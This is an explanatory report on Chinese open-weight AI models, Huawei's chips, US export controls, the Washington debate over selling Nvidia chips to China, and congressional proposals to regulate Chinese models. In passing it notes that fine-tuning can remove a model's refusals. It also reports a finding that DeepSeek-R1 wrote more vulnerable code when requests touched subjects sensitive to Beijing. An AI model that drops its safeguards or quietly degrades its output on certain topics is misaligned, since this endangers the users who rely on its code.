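# The shift of leading open-weight AI models to China and to non-Nvidia chips, and what it means for compute governance

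## Open weights, AI chips and the governance of computing power

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that hold what the model learned in training. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret. A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a licensed partner, and users can reach it only through that service. American companies, Meta above all, pioneered the release of capable open weights. Since mid-2025, the strongest and most downloaded open-weight models have come mainly from Chinese developers; Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, name Moonshot and Alibaba among the leaders. Some Chinese developers now also run their models on Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line, and a few have trained models on them.

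Both changes matter for compute governance, the attempt to influence who develops and uses AI by tracking, allocating or restricting advanced chips and the data centres that house them. ("Compute" means computing power.) The United States has used export controls for this purpose since October 2022. These rules require a government licence to supply goods or technology to certain countries or firms, or for certain uses.

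### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on data of their choosing. Fine-tuning can teach a model Danish law, for example, but it can also remove the model's refusals. The developer cannot see what these users do, cut off their access, or fix flaws in copies already in circulation. It also gives up revenue, because any cloud company with enough chips can sell access to the model unless the licence forbids it. The developer keeps its know-how, usually its training data, and whatever it has not yet released.

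*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are easy to share and hard for governments to control. Closed models leave more room for intervention because their developer can disable them, which is impossible with open weights that others have already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that when a US licensing order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, the company disabled them for all users worldwide.

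Free weights are still expensive to use. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people who want to use such a model will rent it from somebody with a data centre.

### What training and inference ask of a chip

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, most of which consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The heaviest single use is pre-training, the first large training run, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of examples. Developers give the size of a run in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb is

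training FLOPs ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. A model with 50 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOPs. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If 10,000 of them reach 40% of that rate, the run takes about 26 days.

Many recent models are designed to lower N. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each piece of text, which makes the design attractive to anyone short of chips. However, all the parameters must still be held in memory.

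No single chip could train a leading AI model in a reasonable time, so thousands share the work. Each processes a slice of the data, and their corrections to the weights are combined before the next step. Chips sit idle while they wait for the others, so training depends on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic, and the early US controls limited both. After Washington restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the link between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese firm DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

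Much of inference, or running the finished model, is limited by memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) rather than by arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch all the active parameters from memory. If the 50-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 at a byte per parameter, every token requires reading 50 gigabytes. The chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can write at most 67 tokens a second for a single user. Its arithmetic units could handle roughly 10,000, since each token takes only about 2 × N operations. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, so that they all share each fetch. Reading a long prompt also uses much more of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

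Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour and skills, comes between the two and draws on both. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. This makes the H20 relevant, the chip Nvidia designed for China after the H800 too came under export controls. The H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. Lennart Heim, who co-led the 2024 paper, complained in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that officials let such chips keep flowing to China for months despite evidence that they enabled new reasoning abilities.

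Because chips differ so much, analysts often measure total capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one H100. This unit measures only arithmetic speed, so two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently when training models or serving users.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

The first step is design, which requires specialised software called electronic design automation, an area in which American firms are strong. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of accelerator it sells. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and the most relevant here are the 910B, the 910C, and the newer 950PR and 950DT.

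A foundry then makes the chip. In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the finer grades of chip, labelled 10 nanometres and below. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. China's leading foundry, SMIC, reached the 7-nanometre grade without EUV in 2022, using older machines and splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as well beyond what experts had thought possible. The extra exposures take time and make defects more likely.

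High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor. It gives an accelerator its memory bandwidth, allowing the processor to read data very quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most HBM, and in 2026 it is the scarcest part of Chinese AI chips. After news of coming US restrictions on HBM leaked in July 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled what RAND describes as enough for the next few years. The US imposed the restrictions that December.

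The last ingredient is software. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA and Huawei's through CANN. Researchers have written and tuned AI code for CUDA since the start of the deep learning era, so a team that switches away from Nvidia's chips has to rework its code and find new bugs, and the code often runs more slowly at first.

A concentrated supply chain gives control only if someone checks the customers. According to Heim, TSMC made about three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei, through a Chinese firm that posed as the buyer. He estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of about one million Nvidia H100s. Estimates of the number of smuggled Nvidia chips at the time were in the tens of thousands.

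### The classic case for governing compute

The argument that Sastry and colleagues made in February 2024 starts from a comparison of the things that go into AI. Data and algorithms copy at almost no cost. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do with it. Chips have four properties that make them easier to govern:

- They are detectable. A large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre with heavy power and cooling needs, often visible from the air.
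- They are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one person uses it another cannot.
- They are quantifiable. Officials can count chips and check their speed, memory and links.
- Their supply is concentrated in a few firms, and new entrants need many years and billions of dollars.

The paper uses these to derive three things governments could do. They could see who is building what, for instance through reports from cloud companies or a registry of chips. They could steer computing power towards some developers or uses and away from others. And they could enforce rules, for example by limiting how many chips can link together. Its authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable.

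They also explained why regulating use would not be enough. A single copy of a model needs little computing power to run, so inspectors would rarely find it, and thieves could copy even closed weights. They therefore preferred to act earlier, during development, when the hardware is large and hard to hide.

Some of this became law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, when its training exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. The example worked out above would fall just short. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that all such schemes rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Meters inside the chips could provide one, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take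 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated.

### Two assumptions under strain

The case rested on the assumption that frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, needs chips that the United States and its allies control. Sastry and colleagues had warned that the supply chain could change and that restrictions give countries a reason to build their own. Huawei is now the main test of that warning. In spring 2025 Heim estimated that its chips were about four years behind the American state of the art and that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Using three times as many chips means higher power bills and harder engineering, but a determined government may accept both.

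The case for compute governance also assumed that capability stays with whoever owns the computing power. But when a firm publishes a model's weights, everyone else gets the model without paying for the training run. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also lets a developer with few chips gain some of the capability that a richer competitor paid to develop. The 2024 remedy was to act early in development, but that works only where the regulator can reach the developer, and the US government has no inspectors in Hangzhou.

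How much this matters depends on what computing power is for. Heim argued that China would match individual American models anyway, because one training run uses only a small part of a country's chips. In his view, the American advantage is in total computing power, which he estimated at roughly ten times China's and which determines how many companies can compete and how widely an economy can use AI. CSIS takes nearly the opposite view. It projected 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, counting weak and strong chips equally, but argued that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up. The two views answer different questions, and open weights make the CSIS question more pressing, because if a single well-supplied Chinese laboratory keeps up and publishes its model, the rest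 of the world has it too.

### US chip controls, October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules. The account below of the main steps up to September 2025 follows the Congressional Research Service.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send China advanced chips, including the A100 and H100, and the equipment to make them.
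- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800, and to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever in the world they operate.
- December 2024: BIS restricts HBM and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chips that covers most of the world.
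- April 2025: The Trump administration tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule and will not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records; it also warns that using Ascend chips may breach US controls.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government.
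- September 2025: BIS extends its restrictions on listed firms to their affiliates.
- November 2025: BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of licences for Nvidia's more powerful H200, under *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- May 2026: BIS confirms that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad survived the end of the diffusion rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
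- 9 November 2026: BIS prolongs the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: A new rule requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

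People still argue about the diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy AI chips freely, most other countries faced licences and a ceiling on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of refusal. The rule also controlled the export of model weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so open weights were exempt. The control on weights remained in the regulations until November 2026 but was not enforced.

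### Where the disagreements lie

The main dispute in Washington is over whether to sell advanced chips to China. One camp opposes sales and argues that every chip sold fills a gap that Chinese industry cannot yet fill itself. The other supports sales to earn revenue for American firms and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software. A separate group doubts that controlling chips is the right approach once model weights are public, and would regulate the release and use of open models. Chinese officials and companies promote open models as something the whole world can share, and domestic chips as protection against a supplier that may cut them off.

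These positions rest partly on values and largely on disputed facts. If Chinese open models are far behind the best closed ones, or few people use them for anything important, there is less to regulate. Refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China's developers costs American firms money and achieves little if Huawei can soon supply whatever they need, but it could achieve a great deal if a shortage of HBM will hold Huawei back for years. It therefore matters whether developers can train and run leading models without Nvidia, how much computing power China can produce, and whether the controls have slowed its laboratories so far. Even good answers to these questions would not settle what a government that controls chips can still do about a model that anyone can download.

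## Withhold advanced chips from China or sell them: the two American arguments

Both camps in Washington want the United States to lead in AI, but they disagree about how strong China's chip industry is and how American competition would affect it. The division crosses party lines. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, and senators of both parties have spent much of 2026 trying to limit what his administration can approve next.

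### The case for withholding

The most detailed version of this argument is McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published just after Trump's announcement. McGuire argues that computing power is the one part of AI where the United States still has a clear lead, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Computing power also matters more each year, because the amount used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold annually since 2018. On this view, a country short of good chips falls behind however good its engineers are.

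Nvidia's best chip at the end of 2025 was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the companies' published roadmaps imply that it will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Two chips in Huawei's plans for 2026, the 950PR and 950DT, have lower rated performance than the older 910C. McGuire suspects that SMIC struggles to make powerful chips in volume, and that most of the existing 910Cs may contain dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. Huawei could in principle make up for weaker chips by making more of them, so McGuire also compared the total computing power of each company's chips.

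McGuire deliberately chose chip quantities favourable to China: 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison leaves out every other chipmaker. He thinks including them would widen the gap, because Google's chips would add about 34% to Nvidia's total for 2025, while 300,000 chips from the Chinese firm Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's.

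McGuire also estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than its own industry could make in any year until 2028 or 2029. A rough check supports this for 2026 and 2027. Huawei's 910C has about 0.8 times the rated arithmetic speed of an H200, and its 950 has about half. On that measure, Huawei's output in McGuire's generous case would equal 1.3 million H200s in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, less than the three million imported chips in either year. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, those imports would give each company enough chips for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest one running when he wrote.

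The conclusion depends on an assumed figure of three million. McGuire defended this figure as modest because it represented about 9% of the computing power he expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. Before the controls, China had provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue.

An obvious objection is that Chinese models already score nearly as well as American ones, so the shortage cannot be hurting much. Heim's answer, in the RAND commentary, is that benchmark scores are the wrong place to look. He compares chips to production lines in a factory. A manufacturer with few lines can still turn out one flagship product, and benchmarks test only the flagship. Heim also suggests thinking of running AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the available chips. The tenfold American lead that he estimated would then mean ten times as many at work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself.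 (The chart beside this argument gives the two countries shares of 77% and 12%, which is nearer six to one.)

Heim and McGuire both want to keep the controls, but they would judge them differently. McGuire warns that H200 sales would let Chinese laboratories close the gap in models. Heim, writing in spring 2025, expected them to close it anyway and thought the alarm about it was a distraction. The controls could be succeeding by Heim's standard even while Chinese open models top the download charts, but that is harder to argue by McGuire's standard.

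In Congress the argument is more often about security than economics. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told him that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said that nobody she had met, whatever their views on regulating AI, wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records both statements. Warren's point does not depend on McGuire's production figures, because an army needs far fewer chips than an economy, so even modest sales could matter to it. But for the same reason, a modest amount of smuggling might be enough to supply it.

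### The case for selling

Huang gave the committee three principles in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026): the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country, and open models are important to America's freedom to innovate. The second principle shows that he is not asking to sell China everything. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and American customers have been buying its successor, Blackwell, since late 2024.

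His first principle rests mainly on software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, and the tools and fixes they publish make CUDA more useful to other developers. If a large country stops using Nvidia's chips, CUDA loses those contributions. On Nvidia's earnings call in May 2025, soon after Washington had stopped sales of the H20, Huang told investors that China already had AI, and that the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms. He added that controls should not drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

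Because the weights are open, this argument also applies outside China. Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it and will prefer the chips the developer tuned it for. If Chinese laboratories publish the most popular models and tune them for Ascend, as DeepSeek has begun to do, then a company in Jakarta or São Paulo has a reason to buy Huawei's chips. If those laboratories work on Nvidia's chips instead, their free models bring customers to Nvidia.

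David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has argued against leaving China to Huawei. In 2025 he proposed that the winner of the AI race will be the country whose chips and models most of the world uses, so the United States should protect its market share. He defended the H20 sales that summer, arguing that refusing them would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. The reasoning resembles the old argument for protecting infant industries, except that a foreign government provides the protection. Chinese firms that would rather have Nvidia's chips must buy Huawei's. Their money pays for better designs and larger factories, and their complaints help Huawei's engineers fix CANN. In time Huawei has a cheaper and more reliable product, and becomes a serious competitor to Nvidia in countries where American rules allow Nvidia to sell.

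Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's research and, under the terms Trump agreed to, bring revenue to the US government. This is the weakest part of the case for selling while demand exceeds supply. McGuire observes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American orders, in which case it could sell most of the chips it withholds from China to other buyers.

### Whether controls fail and whether they backfire

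People who favour sales often treat the claim that controls do not work and the claim that they strengthen China as the same. Controls are futile if China gets enough computing power anyway, by making chips, smuggling them, renting them abroad or learning to need fewer. They are counterproductive if China ends up with a stronger chip industry than it would have had with Nvidia in the market. Futile controls cost American companies revenue for little gain, but counterproductive ones would be worth lifting even if the sales earned nothing.

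The two claims also fit together badly. Sacks's account of the protected market assumes that Chinese firms would buy Nvidia's chips if they could, so the ban deprives them of something they want. If Huawei could already supply equally good chips in any quantity, it would hardly need protection. An advocate of sales can reconcile the claims by arguing that the ban hurts China at first and helps it later. The choice between a ban and sales then depends largely on how long the first period lasts, and on how much one cares about the next three years compared with the ten after them. Someone who expects AI to transform economies and armies by 2030 has good reason to accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for delaying China now.

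McGuire's production figures are evidence against the claim that export controls are futile. They are much weaker evidence on whether controls backfire, because a company that makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia may still be growing faster than it would have in open competition. His stronger reply to the backfire argument is that bottlenecks limit Huawei's output. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei sells every chip it can finish, keeping Nvidia out does not bring it extra sales.

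This reply weakens Sacks's argument but does not refute it. A guaranteed market can raise Huawei's prices and persuade investors to pay for memory plants that take years to build. Huawei's CANN software can also improve, even if the company ships few chips, because every team that has to make its code run on Ascend finds faults in it.

Another objection, from a reader of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is that counting chips misses Huawei's strategy of competing with whole systems. The reader argued that the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of Huawei's 910C chips through very fast links, makes up in size and memory for what each chip lacks. McGuire had considered these systems and estimated, on generous assumptions, that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix machines and about 600 of the larger SuperPods by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its 72-chip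 racks. Those counts exaggerate the difference, because one SuperPod holds as many chips as 114 Nvidia racks. But fast links only help Huawei use the chips it has, and its total chip output still limits how many systems it can build.

The two sides also mean different things by American infrastructure. McGuire worries that Chinese cloud companies, given enough H200s, would build data centres around the world to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and thought the chip shortage was the main reason. But a data centre that Alibaba filled with Nvidia chips in Malaysia would count as a success under Huang's first principle, since it would run on American technology. Who is right depends on whether influence belongs to the company that makes the chips or the one that operates them. McGuire seems to have the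 better argument on this point, because a cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, while a chipmaker cannot ordinarily switch off a chip it has sold.

ChinaTalk's readers also discussed a compromise in which American firms would sell China chips comparable to its own, so that Chinese chipmakers would keep investing in catching up while losing their profits to imports. One reader doubted that Beijing would ever accept this. The same doubt applies to Huang's and Sacks's proposals, and the H200 tested it.

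### The H200 decision and Beijing's response

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The chip has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best that China could legally buy. A rule issued in January 2026 limited exports of a chip to China to half of its American sales and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. Sending the chips through the United States was also meant to let the government collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News.

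Beijing had already refused imports of the H20 and was slow to admit the H200. By July 2026 Washington had licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China's government began granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which cannot supply the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). Also in August, Nvidia told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026,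 *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

Sales then exceeded Nvidia's forecast. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion for licensed Hopper products in the company's third quarter. That is about 4% of Nvidia's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025, so these sales did little to finance research. If every chip was an H200 and cost $25,000 to $30,000, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 of them, or about 3% of the three million in McGuire's scenario.

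They were also the last for now. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and no longer included any in its forecasts. Washington had not withdrawn its permission, but that same week it was tightening its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia's board had dismissed Huang on 12 November, partly because of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle Nvidia products into China, which it denies. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, sees his return as a sign that Nvidia may now be more closely bound to American policy.

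The episode is awkward for both sides. McGuire had written that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better. Washington then offered a better chip, and Beijing kept most of the supply out for eight months. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but a simpler explanation is that China's leaders were willing to accept a shortage for a few years to guarantee customers for domestic chips. McGuire did not consider that possibility. Sacks reached much the same conclusion in December 2025, when he said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. If so, his own argument for selling is weaker, because Nvidia cannot keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA if their government will not let them buy the chips. Supporters of withholding spent a year opposing large chip sales that did not happen, but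 only because of Beijing's caution and Nvidia's later retreat.

### The bills before Congress

A year earlier, Nvidia had defeated a similar effort. With White House support, it persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, from the annual defence bill. In September 2026 the issue returned when Trump met Xi Jinping and Senate Democrats, Warren among them, pressed the president about chips, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes. By 9 December three export-control bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) expected Congress to pass it within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their terms:

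- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act aims to catch diverted chips. The Commerce Department would have to make sure that advanced AI chips sent abroad can be traced, either by their location or through checks on inventory.
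- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened the section on servicing, so that companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China. An earlier version banned it outright.

Under the first bill, Washington could keep licensing the H200 case by case unless Congress objected. The bill would write into law roughly the line Trump has drawn so far between older chips and Blackwell. The MATCH Act may matter more for the argument between the two camps because it would limit Huawei's ability to make chips. Somebody who accepts everything Sacks says about protected markets could still support it, since a rival that cannot buy chipmaking machines has trouble turning its profits into chips. The cost would fall heavily on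 ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Smuggling gave the bills their final push. For years Huang had said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. At the December hearing he conceded that smugglers were moving computers that contain them, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He said in his written statement that no company could stop this alone. That week Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, asked Huang why he now supported the kind of legislation that Nvidia had spent $5 million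 fighting. Huang said he did not recall the remark Banks meant.

Banks has since claimed that more than 60% of Americans oppose sending China the best chips. The Ronald Reagan Institute survey he cited found a slightly lower share, with 57% favouring strict limits on such sales and 36% opposing those limits (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). A larger share, 64%, wanted chip policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage, while 24% preferred to let American firms sell abroad.

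### What each side has to be right about

Few of the facts in dispute are matters of principle, and evidence could in time settle several of them. Those who would withhold chips need most of the following to be true:

- More computing power would give China a substantial advantage, either through better models or, as Heim argues, through using AI far more widely.
- Chinese factories cannot close the gap before that advantage matters. This requires the controls on equipment and memory to hold as well as those on finished chips.
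- Smuggled and rented chips remain few compared with what China would buy if it could.
- The shortage does not make Huawei improve much faster than Beijing's own industrial policy would have made it improve anyway.

Those who would sell depend on a different set of facts:

- Beijing would let Chinese developers buy enough American chips, over enough years, to keep them on CUDA. Its conduct in 2026 suggests otherwise.
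- Nvidia's sales would replace Huawei's. If Huawei sells everything it can make, they would simply add to China's total.
- Having Chinese developers on an American platform gives the United States something it can use, such as revenue, influence over standards or a threat to cut them off. The threat works only if Washington is prepared to carry it out, and each time it does so it gives China another reason to leave.
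- Whatever China's laboratories and armed forces gain from the chips in the meantime is a tolerable price.

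## The argument for regulating open models and their use

Neither withholding chips nor selling them affects a Chinese model that an American company has already downloaded. Some members of Congress and the administration therefore want rules for the models, or for who may use them and where. They worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers, that the models contain flaws buyers cannot see, and that criminals can remove the safeguards. A rule that helps with one of these problems may not help with another.

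### The House inquiry

The most detailed official version of this argument is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees began their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the food delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

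Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb says, however, that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", as AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports. Anysphere built Composer 2, its own-brand flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot, which the public learned only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into service, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each, so the total may have been as little as $125,000.

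The committees found that Chinese models are widespread in the American economy but hard to track, because companies can download them for free without creating a purchase record. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. The committees also found that companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model offers the same combination. They believe Beijing is using cheap open models to make the world dependent on them, and that Chinese developers have begun to profit from that dependence.

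### How far the Huawei comparison goes

The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products with no visible sign of its origin.

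The comparison is a good account of how cheap technology spreads, but it is less convincing about dependence. A mobile network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer closes down. Switching models can be inconvenient, but it is much easier than rebuilding a phone network. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

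Dependence could still grow through later versions. A company that has built its tools around Qwen will want Qwen's successor, and Alibaba will set the terms for using it. The committees point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Kimi K3's licence, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, requires a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach an agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The committees also note that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

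The security argument does not depend on the Huawei comparison. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China, but doing so does not change what the model learned in training. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the request touched on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. Such a flaw matters more in a coding tool than in a chatbot that answers questions about holiday rentals.

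The committees also examined Chinese military procurement. One tender, for a cyber training facility, required DeepSeek, and another project called for running models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. This is good evidence that the Chinese army finds the models useful, but it isn't evidence that Airbnb's copy of Qwen is unsafe.

### What the committees recommend

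The committees make 12 recommendations under five headings:

- build an American alternative
- know what is running
- share threat information and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction, meaning the use of fraudulent accounts to distil American models
- set durable rules and work with allies

The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the committee chairmen asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. Other measures include a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and regular government evaluation of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure,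 according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the ban would cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver.

Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer its guests under these measures, except in work done under a federal contract. The chairmen asked for surprisingly little, given that they had just invoked Huawei.

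### The July 2026 fight over a ban

Others in Washington had wanted more. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, which set off an argument across Silicon Valley about bans on Chinese models, as Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports. The idea was older than the model. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans that officials had considered in 2025:

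- The Commerce Department would put several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would issue an advisory discouraging companies from using Chinese models.
- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department would use its powers over domestic supply chains to target the models.

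Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all four plans. By July 2026 some of those officials had left the government, and Kimi K3 revived the plans.

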